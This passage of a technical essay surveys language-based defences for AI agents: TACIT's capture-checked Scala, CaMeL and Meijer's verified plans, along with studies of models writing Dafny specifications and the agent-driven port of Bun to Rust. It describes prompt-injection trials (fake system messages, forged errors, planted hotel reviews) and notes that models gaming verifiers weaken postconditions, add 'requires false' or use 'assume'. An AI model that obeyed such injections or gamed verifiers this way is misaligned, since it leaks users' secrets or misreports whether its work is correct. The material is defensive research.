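  val clean = key.map(s => s.trim)
  writeClassified("secrets/clean.txt", clean)
}
```

The compiler accepts this one and rejects the next, which would copy the key into an ordinary file:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val out = access("notes.txt")
  val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
  key.map(s => out.write(s))
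}
```

The two snippets differ in the function they pass to `map`:

| | Accepted snippet | Rejected snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `s => s.trim` | `s => out.write(s)` |
| Capabilities in its body | none | `out` |
| Its type | `String -> String` | `String ->{out} Unit` |
| Type that `map` requires | `String -> U` | `String -> U` |
| Result | fits, with U = String | error, because `{out}` is not empty |

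A pure function can pass on information only through its result, and `map` wraps that result in `Classified` again. `Classified` also has a method that reveals its contents, but calling it requires a capability that the agent doesn't hold. Printing inside `map` fails the same check as writing, because `println` needs a capability too.

The check can also reject harmless code. In one benchmark run, an agent passed `map` a function that wrote classified text to a file that was itself in the secrets directory. The compiler rejected the function because it held a file handle, and the compiler doesn't check where the file is. The agent could have used `writeClassified` instead, so it only needed to rewrite the code.

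Many tasks require understanding a secret document, such as summarising a contract, which pure text operations can't do. For these tasks, TACIT has a `chat` function that sends classified text to a second model the user trusts, such as one running on the user's own computer. The answer comes back wrapped, so the agent can deliver a summary without reading it. If the agent prints the answer, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the actual text.

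### Capabilities that end with their block

An agent opens part of the file system with a function whose signature, slightly simplified, is:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The function creates a `FileSystem` capability, passes it to the block and returns the block's result. Nothing should be able to use the capability after the block ends. But the block might return something that still contains it, such as the function `() => fs.access("a.txt").read()`, where `fs` is the capability. Calling the returned function later would read the file.

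The result type T prevents this. The function has the type `() ->{fs} String`, which includes `fs`, a name that exists only inside the block. T also has to be valid outside the block, so it can't include `fs`, and the compiler rejects the snippet. The compiler also rejects code that returns the capability inside a list or another container. In one of the published examples, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from its block and got a compile error.

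Similar functions open access to named network hosts and named commands. Types control how long these permissions last, but TACIT checks some of their limits at run time. For instance, the compiler can't always determine which path a program will compute, so the library tests each path and raises an error if it is outside `root`.

### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala lets programmers override the type checker. A *cast*, for example, gives a value whatever type the programmer chooses, so it could change a function's type from `String ->{out} Unit` to `String -> Unit`. The function would still hold the file handle, but `map` would accept it.

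TACIT therefore compiles agent code in *safe mode*, a restricted form of Scala. Safe mode bans unchecked casts, unchecked pattern matches, the annotations and library features that switch off checks, and reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate its own parts while it runs. It also turns on capture checking and null tracking. Agent code may use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves.

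Safe mode allows exceptions, the error signals that interrupt a program, because events such as division by zero or running out of memory can raise them anywhere. An error message could contain part of a secret, so the runtime catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as classified.

Libraries sometimes need a forbidden feature for a harmless purpose. For example, a function might store earlier results in a hidden table to avoid recomputing them. A programmer can mark a module that does this `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the rules, but must then check by hand or prove formally that its hidden effects don't affect the code that uses it.

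The type system underlying capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a proof that safe mode itself controls capabilities as promised.

### Combining snippets, sessions and sub-agents

An agent usually submits many snippets in a session, and later ones can use names that earlier ones defined. The two below adapt an example by Odersky and colleagues:

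```
// first snippet
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  chat("Summarize:", readClassified("secret/contract.txt"))
}

// second snippet, submitted later
val length = summary.map(s => s.length)
```

The compiler checks the second snippet using only the type of `summary` from the first, `Classified[String]`, and infers that `length` has the type `Classified[Int]`. This is the `let` rule from the first section, applied to a session instead of a nested expression. If the types of all existing names correctly describe their values, an accepted snippet adds only names for which this is also true, so it remains true after any number of snippets. The second snippet can't use the file-system capability from the first, because that capability couldn't leave its block.

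The model reads each snippet's output before it writes the next snippet, so information can also pass between snippets through the agent's conversation. Classified values appear in the conversation only as `Classified(****)`, so the model can't copy a secret into the text of a later program.

An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent. If the first agent holds the capabilities `docs` and `out`, it can pass on only `docs`, and the compiler will reject any code from the sub-agent that uses `out`. The sub-agent can pass on some of its own capabilities in the same way, so no chain of sub-agents ends up with more than the first agent had. This argument assumes that every relevant effect, including messages between agents, requires a capability. Odersky and colleagues didn't test TACIT with several agents.

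### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including keys, a database and confidential documents. They gave an agent 12 ordinary tasks, some of which required work on the secret documents, such as summarising an incident report. They combined each task with 10 kinds of prompt injection, for 120 trials. The simpler injections placed instructions in notes or code comments. Others imitated system messages, faked errors, claimed the secrets were test data or supplied ready-made Scala code. In 11 more trials, a malicious user asked for secrets directly (five trials) or posed as someone with authority (six trials).

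Two models ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped as `Classified` and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if secret content appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with a malicious user | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 0 | 3 |
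| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with a malicious user | 0 | 8 |

Without the wrapper, the result depended heavily on the model. Sonnet resisted every injection, so its 120 injection trials give no evidence that the types prevented anything. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the trials with a malicious user, which numbered only 11 per model. A system that leaked one time in five would still have about a 9% chance of showing no leaks in 11 trials.

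The case for TACIT therefore rests mainly on the typing argument, which covers every program the compiler accepts. The experiment gives some evidence that the implementation has no obvious security hole, but the attacks Odersky and colleagues describe targeted the agent, not bugs in the compiler or the library.

The agents also completed more ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's from 88.3% to 90.0%. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may come from the set-up. Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

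### Whether agents can work in typed Scala

A safe system is of little use if agents can't write programs that it accepts, so Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that called tools in the usual way. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub. The percentages are the share of tasks solved, averaged over 10 runs for τ²-bench.

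| Model | Airline, tool calls → Scala | Retail, tool calls → Scala | SWE-bench Lite, tool calls → Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | not tested |

Every model did slightly better in Scala on τ²-bench. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the structured results and the compiler's error messages. But a Scala program can also combine several tool calls in one step, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this from the other two. The published Scala functions for the airline and retail tasks also contain no capture sets or classified values. The gains are therefore evidence that models can work in typed Scala, but little evidence of how they handle capabilities.

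SWE-bench Lite is the more relevant test, because agents had to read and edit files through the capability library. MiniMax solved 125 problems with the library and 130 with ordinary tools. The loss is small, but this result comes from a single model.

Compile errors caused little delay. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the snippets had to be retried, depending on the model and domain, and those usually compiled after one or two retries. Common mistakes included mishandled null values and text containing a dollar sign, which has a special meaning in Scala.

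### What TACIT trusts and what it leaves open

The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, the capability library, the software that runs accepted programs and the second model that reads classified text. The second model must not carry anything over from one request to the next, because it could then repeat a secret from a classified request in its plain answer to a later one. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and a domain such as airline bookings needs a few hundred more.

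Users also have to configure TACIT correctly. The project's README, lampepfl's *TACIT*, advises them to disable the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools, which would otherwise bypass the compiler. According to the same README, the software did not yet use the compiler's safe mode. A separate program enforced the restrictions by searching the code for forbidden text patterns. This is weaker than checking the syntax tree, because a text search can miss a forbidden operation written in an unexpected way.

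A newer copy of the README, Glama's *TACIT*, describes an option that turns on the compiler's safe mode, but it is inconsistent about whether the option is on by default. It also describes outer limits that an administrator can set on directories, commands and hosts. The agent writes its own requests for access, so if the administrator sets no limit on hosts, only the list in the agent's code applies. Newer versions can also send classified data to a permitted host. On that description, the types alone don't keep a secret from a host the agent chooses, so the administrator has to limit the hosts.

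Odersky and colleagues exclude some leaks from the guarantee. A pure function could take longer for some secrets than for others, and anyone who timed it would learn something about the secret. The guarantee also excludes external commands. Once an agent starts a program such as `git`, Scala's rules don't apply to that program, and the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox as a second barrier.

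An agent can also do the wrong thing with access it legitimately has. If drafts and originals share a directory, an agent with access to it can delete either, and the program will pass the type check. An administrator can protect the originals by keeping them in a separate directory and confining the agent to the drafts. `Classified` doesn't protect secret files from damage either. According to Glama's copy of the README, an agent can wrap any text as classified and write it over a secret file, unless the administrator turns off such writes.

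### CaMeL, which tracks data at run time

CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection by Debenedetti and colleagues, labels data and tracks the labels while the program runs. One model plans the task by writing code in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the code and checks the labels. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), claims that untrusted data can't change the program's sequence of steps, because CaMeL derives the steps from the user's request alone.

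Odersky and colleagues object that CaMeL's language has no user-defined or recursive functions, and that CaMeL can't require part of a program to be pure. They argue that checking full programs in advance by tracing their data would take an enormous amount of computation, whereas a capture checker can examine each function separately. They also note that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This last objection matters less within a single task, because CaMeL's planning model works from the request and doesn't need to read the data. It matters more when the conversation continues and the model sees earlier results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a response by other authors, also calls for checks before execution and proposes a formally verified intermediate language for CaMeL, along with a screening step for the user's first prompt.

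Both systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks in which emails, files and web pages contain injected instructions. CaMeL's own team reported its figures, and Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT with the same two models.

| Domain and attack trials per model | Model | Tasks completed, CaMeL / TACIT | Successful attacks, CaMeL / TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 144 | gemini-2.5-pro | 52.8% / 56.9% | 0 / 0 |
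| Banking, 144 | o4-mini-high | 62.5% / 59.0% | 1 / 0 |
| Workspace, 574 | gemini-2.5-pro | 53.8% / 50.5% | 0 / 0 |
| Workspace, 574 | o4-mini-high | 81.4% / 52.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Slack, 105 | gemini-2.5-pro | 48.6% / 40.0% | 0 / 0 |
| Slack, 105 | o4-mini-high | 68.6% / 47.6% | 0 / 0 |
| Travel, 140 | gemini-2.5-pro | 1.4% / 64.3% | 0 / 0 |
| Travel, 140 | o4-mini-high | 74.3% / 68.6% | 0 / 1 |

Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. In TACIT's case, the user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues reasonably regard this as a weakness of the scoring, since TACIT's policy allows a user to see public reviews.

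They also describe the two systems as comparably useful, but the table only partly supports this. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in all four domains, with leads of 28.5 percentage points in Workspace and 21 in Slack. TACIT's one large advantage is in Travel with gemini-2.5-pro, where CaMeL almost always failed.

Purity may also have contributed less to the AgentDojo results than to those of the safety experiment. The published functions for sending money or email require no capability, and the agent's instructions include a warning that side effects inside a function passed to `map` happen immediately. This suggests that a function passed to `map` could act on what it read. If so, the main protection in AgentDojo was that the agent never saw the untrusted text.

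### Meijer's verified plans

TACIT checks one snippet at a time, so an agent can look at an unclassified result before deciding what to do next. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposes checking the whole plan before any of it runs. The model writes a list of tool calls with names in place of results that don't exist yet, for example "fetch the emails, call them `emails_fetched`, and summarise `emails_fetched`". An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step, because the plan is complete before the emails are fetched. A malicious tool description could still influence the plan, so a verifier checks the plan against a policy, such as a rule that text from fetched emails must not reach an outside address.

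AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), based on a talk by Meijer, illustrates the idea in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file or remove a file. The safety property has rules for finishing and reading but none for removing, so no plan that removes a file can be proved safe. For a plan that reads a file, the proof must cover every text the file might contain. This is proof-carrying code with an agent as the producer. In another talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer proposes using automatic logic solvers to check plans against a company's business rules.

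normalform-ai's *Guardians Synergies* identifies the open-source implementation as metareflection/guardians. Meijer acknowledges in his article that nobody has formally measured how planning everything in advance affects an agent's performance. It probably makes the agent less flexible, because the plan has to provide for every result that might call for a different next step.

Capabilities don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has, but verified plans can help. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent plans to delete `*.txt`, meaning every text file. If the postcondition is only that the two files are gone, the plan satisfies it. Meijer adds a *frame condition*, a statement of what must stay unchanged, to the deletion tool's specification. Under this condition, files that don't match the given pattern remain. He concludes that the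 plan now fails, but this condition alone isn't enough, because every text file matches `*.txt`. The task needs its own frame condition, that every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` remains. Then the verifier can reject the plan whenever another text file might exist.

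## Proving programs of several functions written by language models

In Meijer's verified plans, a person specifies each tool beforehand, and the model only arranges the calls. A model that writes a program of several functions usually has to write their specifications too, because the proof of each function depends on what the others guarantee. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) tested whether models can do this in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. Given eight attempts at each program in the paper's benchmark, DafnyComp, the best of 13 models wrote specifications that the verifier accepted for only 7% of the programs. The paper cites success rates of 58% and 68% on two earlier benchmarks, which it classes as single-function tests.

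### From a specification to proof obligations

Dafny translates a program and its specification into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. The Boogie verifier then generates *proof obligations*, logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. The automatic solver Z3 tries to prove each one. If Z3 proves them all, Dafny accepts the program. Otherwise, Dafny reports which condition it could not prove, and where.

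The method below, adapted from an example by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n.

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures  2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant 2 * total == k * (k + 1)
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

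A loop can run any number of times, so the verifier can't go through it pass by pass. It relies on *loop invariants*, conditions that are true when the loop starts and stay true after every pass. Here they lead to four obligations:

- The invariants hold at the start. With k = 0 and total = 0, they become 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition, and 2 · 0 = 0 · 1.
- Each pass preserves them. Suppose 2 · total = k(k + 1) before a pass. The pass adds k + 1 to the total, so twice the new total is k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2), which is the same formula for the new k. A pass runs only if k < n, so the new k is at most n.
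- They imply the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when k < n is false. Together with k ≤ n this gives k = n, so 2 · total = n(n + 1).
- The loop ends, because n − k falls by one on each pass and never drops below zero.

Without the second invariant, the code would compute the same sum, but Dafny would reject it because it could not relate the total to n when the loop stops. Invariants help Dafny prove the function that contains them. As with `Double` and `Triple`, a caller's proof uses only the *contract*, the clauses before the opening brace. Besides the precondition and postcondition, a contract can list the memory that a function may read or change and name a quantity that shrinks with every recursive call.

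### Two functions that verify separately

`DigitSum`, adapted from the project page of *Local Success Does Not Compose*, adds the digits of a number. `Chain` passes the result to `SumTo`.

```
method DigitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
{
  var rest := n;
  sum := 0;
  while rest > 0
    invariant sum >= 0
  {
    sum := sum + rest % 10;
    rest := rest / 10;
  }
}

method Chain(n: int) returns (s: int)
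{
  var d := DigitSum(n);
  s := SumTo(d);
}
```

Dafny accepts `SumTo` and `DigitSum` but rejects `Chain`, because it can't prove the precondition of the call to `SumTo`, n ≥ 0. `DigitSum` has no postcondition, so in the proof of `Chain`, d could be any integer. But `DigitSum` never returns a negative number, so every run would satisfy the precondition. For the input 382, `DigitSum` returns 13 and `SumTo` returns 91.

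Adding `ensures sum >= 0` to the contract of `DigitSum` fixes the problem. The loop invariant already states this condition, but it sits inside the body, where the proof of `Chain` can't use it. A different caller might need more, such as the exact digit sum. To state that, the programmer would write a separate mathematical definition, called `Digits` here:

| Postcondition of `DigitSum` | What follows about d after `d := DigitSum(382)` | Call to `SumTo(d)` |
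|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | rejected |
| `sum >= 0` | d ≥ 0 | accepted |
| `sum == Digits(n)` | d = 13 | accepted, if Dafny can also prove that `Digits` is never negative |

Dafny accepts `DigitSum` in all three versions, given suitable invariants. Checking `DigitSum` by itself therefore doesn't show whether its contract is strong enough for the rest of the program.

### Building DafnyComp

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early form of the benchmark, and Xu and colleagues then devoted a paper to it. They started from a collection of LeetCode programming puzzles with Python solutions and tests, and kept the 1,847 functions that had one input, one output, at least ten lines and a high score for branching. They then joined these into chains of two to five functions, with each function's output becoming the next one's input. They discarded chains with mismatched types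 or failed tests, which left 1,200 Python programs.

Claude Sonnet 4 translated these programs into Dafny piece by piece and wrote specifications for them. It had up to ten rounds to correct each program using the verifier's messages, and succeeded with 564 of them (47%). Xu and colleagues kept 300, with equal numbers of short, medium and long chains. The median program needs seven loop invariants and four assertions.

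They made each task by deleting the contracts and asking a model to restore them, so each task has at least one solution that Dafny accepts.

The table gives the results for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Verified with one attempt | Verified with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.67% | 7.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.33% | 3.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2.00% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0% | 1.00% |
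| o4-mini | 0% | 0.67% |
| GPT-4o | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

With eight attempts, every model produced valid Dafny for at least 86% of the tasks, so syntax was not the main obstacle to verification. Xu and colleagues report an average verification rate of 3.69%, but the eight-attempt rates they list for the 13 models average about 1.3%.

Xu, Li and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The benchmark now has 400 programs, 100 of which have a more complex structure than a chain. On the chains, the best model scores only 2% with eight attempts, and most models stay below 1%. Giving models more computation at test time did not remove the difficulty.

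### How much of the failure comes from combining functions

Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures from three model families. In 39.2% of them, a contract was missing, too weak or otherwise unsuitable for the rest of the program, as in `Chain`. In 21.7%, the code and the annotations did not match, and one model wrote `assert 0 >= 1`. In another 14.1%, an argument about a loop or recursion failed. For example, in a recursive function for the greatest common divisor, the model didn't name the quantity that shrinks with each call, so Dafny could not prove that the function ends. The remaining 25% were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems.

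Only contract failures clearly come from combining functions, since a false invariant or a missing termination argument can also stop a single function from verifying. A longer program has more places to fail. If each function verified independently 58.4% of the time, the rate on one of the earlier benchmarks, a program with DafnyComp's average of 3.2 functions would verify about 18% of the time (0.584 to the power 3.2). The functions in DafnyComp are also unusually complex, so their individual rate may be lower. At 25% per function, about 1% of programs would verify even if combining functions added no difficulty. Testing the same functions one at a time would show how much difficulty combining them adds.

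The 2025 evaluation also had a confusing prompt. The task is to restore deleted preconditions and postconditions, but the instructions in the printed version are to fill in invariants and assertions and leave the preconditions and postconditions exactly as they are. A model that followed these instructions literally would often fail.

The evidence from Xu and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the failures reflect a limit of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced verified programs in 47% of its attempts while building the benchmark, but solved only 3.33% of the tasks. During construction it could choose the code and see the verifier's messages, and in the test it could do neither. Yan and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on Dafny programs, then trained them further using the verifier's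 verdict as a reward. They report that these small models beat all the strong models they compared on DafnyComp. If the transformer design were the obstacle, training small language models on Dafny should not have helped this much.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write specifications and tested it on DafnyComp-Spec, a version of the benchmark with extra tests. About 50% more programs verified with its specifications than with those of a model trained only on examples. This gain is relative, so the share of programs that verified may still be low.

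### Progress on single tasks

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the 2025 version of DafnyComp, does far better when it is given the contracts. *DafnyBench* (2024) supplies the code and contracts for 782 programs, and the model has to restore deleted invariants and assertions. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86.2% of these tasks with DafnyPro's repair tools. The paper also warns that some of the programs don't compile and that cheating had inflated earlier scores.

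When DafnyBench appeared, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved about 68% of its tasks. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) re-ran it with newer models, the best of which solved about 89%. The paper reported that progress had raised the rate to 96%, but this is the share of tasks that at least one of the models solved, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the same re-run.

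Breen and colleagues raised the single-model result to 92.7% with AxDafny, a system that returns the verifier's error messages to the model and lets it try again, up to 20 times. Feedback accounts for much of this score:

| Model | DafnyBench, one attempt | DafnyBench, with AxDafny |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6% | 88.9% |

These gains suggest that DafnyComp's results, from attempts without error messages, understate what a model could do with a verifier at hand.

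Bursuc and colleagues use the term *vericoding* for a harder task, in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, and they report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The 27% reflects both a harder language and harder tasks. Dafny and Verus leave most of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write the proof steps itself. Most vericoding tasks ask for exactly one function, but nearly two thirds of the usable Lean tasks come from a source whose tasks require several functions and a proof that they work together. One such task asks for functions that insert into and remove from a heap (a structure for keeping items in order of priority) and a proof that removing every element yields a sorted list.

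Models can also write good contracts for moderately complex programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together to write contracts, invariants and other proof hints for 110 Dafny programs. With repair, they solved 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts, needing two on average. They failed on fast modular exponentiation and prime factorisation, whose hand-written solutions needed 4 and 10 *lemmas* (separately proved statements that support the main proof).

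*SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to produce verified programs from English descriptions for 91.6% of 178 tasks, compared with 85.4% for the best competing method using the same model. Its software sorts each verifier error into one of four kinds and gives the model a repair prompt for that kind. For example, if an invariant is missing, the software prompts the model only for invariants.

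All 13 models tested in the 2025 version of DafnyComp predate Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Today's models would probably do much better on it, especially with feedback. The single-task results do not show how much better, because most of these tasks either supply the contracts or require only one contract.

### Verified programs that run out of time

`SumTo` meets its specification with a loop of n passes, and a method that computes n(n + 1)/2 directly would meet it too. The loop would be far too slow for an n of a trillion, but Dafny accepts both versions because the postcondition does not limit running time.

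Breen and colleagues measured how often this matters. They translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications and asked AxDafny for code with proofs. It produced verified solutions for 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt. They then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran them on the competition's tests, which have time and memory limits.

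| | Easy problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Verified | 75 | 52 |
| Verified and passed the tests | 32 | 6 |
| Verified but exceeded the time limit | 39 | 44 |
| Verified but exceeded the memory limit | 4 | 2 |

None of the 127 verified solutions failed because of a wrong answer. That is good evidence for the specifications, although a program that runs out of time may never reach the tests that would have exposed an error. Breen and colleagues give two reasons for the slow runs. AxDafny may use an algorithm that is easy to verify but inefficient, and Dafny's translation of sets and maps into Python is slower than ordinary Python. The published counts don't show how many of the algorithms were too slow regardless of the translation.

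The compiler must also be trusted, because the proof is about the Dafny program and the computer runs the compiled translation. According to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2026), neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has been proved correct, and people have found soundness bugs in both. The paper presents versions of the compiler and of the part that generates proof obligations that have been proved correct for a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and method calls.

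### Weak postconditions

A specification can also constrain the result only partly. Huang and colleagues' SpecRL study uses a method `Max`, which returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. If its contract requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element, Dafny accepts the method, but the contract also permits the result 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The extreme case is `ensures true`, which permits every result.

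If S is the set of input-output pairs that a contract permits and P is the set that the program produces, Dafny proves that P ⊆ S. Huang and colleagues call a specification *complete* if S ⊆ P also holds, meaning that it permits only pairs the program produces, but Dafny doesn't check this.

Models have an incentive to exploit the gap when their only goal is to pass the verifier. Liu and colleagues describe weakening the postcondition as a common failure, and their prompt for writing the code forbids any change to the specification. AxDafny compares contracts before and after each attempt and rejects a program if any original clause is missing. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof, such as `assume`. As described, the comparison would still allow an added precondition such as `requires false`, which no input satisfies, so any code would verify.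 A second model then reviews the program for tricks that the fixed checks miss, and the benchmark's rules forbid changes to the supplied specification.

These measures protect an existing specification, but they don't help if it was weak from the start. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their benchmark that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in automatic translation between languages, and others were written by people who had not captured everything in the English description. Breen and colleagues had a model compare their 250 specifications with the original problems. The model flagged 14, which they corrected.

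### Testing the specification

Tests can find such weaknesses if they check the contract instead of the code. A test can call `Max` on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and assert that the result is 5. Dafny verifies the test using only the contract of `Max`, as it does for any caller. The weak contract implies that the result is at least 5, but not that it equals 5, so Dafny rejects the test. Once the contract also states that the result is an element of the array, the assertion follows.

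In the annotation study with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the test suites exposed every specification defect in the programs. Ordinary assertions missed a few defects, mostly preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong, so the suites also needed statements that Dafny should reject. For example, if a method should not accept an empty array but its precondition allows one, tests on ordinary arrays still pass. A test that calls the method on an empty array exposes the mistake, because Dafny accepts a call it should reject. The study covered 110 programs of moderate complexity with good tests, so it doesn't show that a few examples are enough for a large program.

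SpecRL generates its tests automatically by running the code on an input, recording the output and replacing it with a wrong one. A good specification should reject the input paired with the wrong output. The table shows the results of testing two contracts for `Max` on four such pairs. The stronger contract has no precondition and also requires the result to be one of the elements when the array is non-empty.

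| Input | Correct output | Altered output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | permits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | permits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | permits | permits |

The weak contract scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. A contract that also requires −1 for an empty array rejects all four. During training, a specification gets this score only if Dafny accepts it, so a strong contract that the model's code doesn't meet gets no credit. The 7-billion-parameter model's completeness on DafnyComp-Spec was about 26% higher, in relative terms, than that of the model trained only on examples.

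However, these tests assume the code is correct. If `Max` had a bug and returned the last element of the array, SpecRL would record the last element as the correct output, and a contract that described the bug exactly would get full marks. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving that the code and its specification are equivalent, which covers all inputs instead of a sample. But if one model writes both and misunderstands the request, the proof can still succeed when both are wrong. Tests from the user, or expected answers written by someone else, don't depend on the code.

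In a program of several functions, the callers test some of the contracts. If the postcondition of `DigitSum` is too weak, Dafny rejects `Chain`. Nothing inside the program tests the outermost contract. `Chain` has no postcondition, so once `DigitSum` guarantees a non-negative result, Dafny would accept `Chain` even if its last line were changed to `s := 0`. To trust the answer, a person has to check the outermost contract and any definitions it uses, such as `Digits`. A model can write the inner contracts without anyone reviewing them, because a mistake in one can make the proof fail but can't make Dafny accept a program that violates the outermost contract.

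## The translation of Bun into Rust by coding agents

Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, is far larger than the programs in DafnyComp, whose chains of functions have at most five links. It also includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools, and users download it over 22 million times a month. In May 2026, coding agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, into Rust in 11 days. Nobody wrote a formal specification for Bun, so the main automatic checks on the result were Rust's type system and Bun's existing tests.

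*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the translation. Jarred Sumner created Bun and directed the agents. His account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model that did the translation.

Sumner wanted stricter control of memory. A Zig programmer has to free each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. This is harder in Bun because it shares memory with a JavaScript engine that frees memory on its own schedule. In a sample of 13 bugs that his team had recently fixed, four were *use-after-free* errors, in which a program uses memory it has already freed, and five were leaks. According to Bun's plan for the rewrite, quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, 75 past bugs would not compile in a language with checks like Rust's.

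### Ownership and borrowing

In Rust, every value has one *owner*, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value automatically. Passing a value such as a string to a function *moves* it, and the caller can't use the old name afterwards. A *reference* borrows a value without owning it. At any moment, a value can have either any number of references that only read it or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlive the value.

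The compiler rejects this program:

```
let text = String::from("notes.txt");
let path = &text;
drop(text);
println!("{path}");
```

The first line makes `text` the owner of some memory, and the second makes `path` a reference to it. A reference's *lifetime* is the part of the program during which it must stay valid. The lifetime of `path` runs from the second line to the fourth, which uses it for the last time. The third line moves `text` into `drop`, which frees the memory in the middle of that lifetime. If the compiler allowed this, the fourth line would be a use-after-free. The program compiles if the last two lines are swapped.

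The rules also work across functions. A function's type shows which references its result depends on, so the compiler can check a call without reading the function's body. As long as the compiler and the libraries are correct, a program in *safe Rust*, the part of the language without the keyword `unsafe`, has no *undefined behaviour*, whether a human or a model wrote it. This term covers errors after which the language puts no limit on what the program may do, such as a use-after-free or two threads changing the same memory at once. The program can still produce wrong results or leak memory, though automatic freeing makes leaks rarer.

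### How the agents divided the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents reviewed each proposal. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) reports that the resulting table had 2,253 rows. This outside analysis relied on AI agents, so it deserves some caution. The table served a similar purpose to contracts in Dafny, because agents working on different files could rely on the same decisions about memory.

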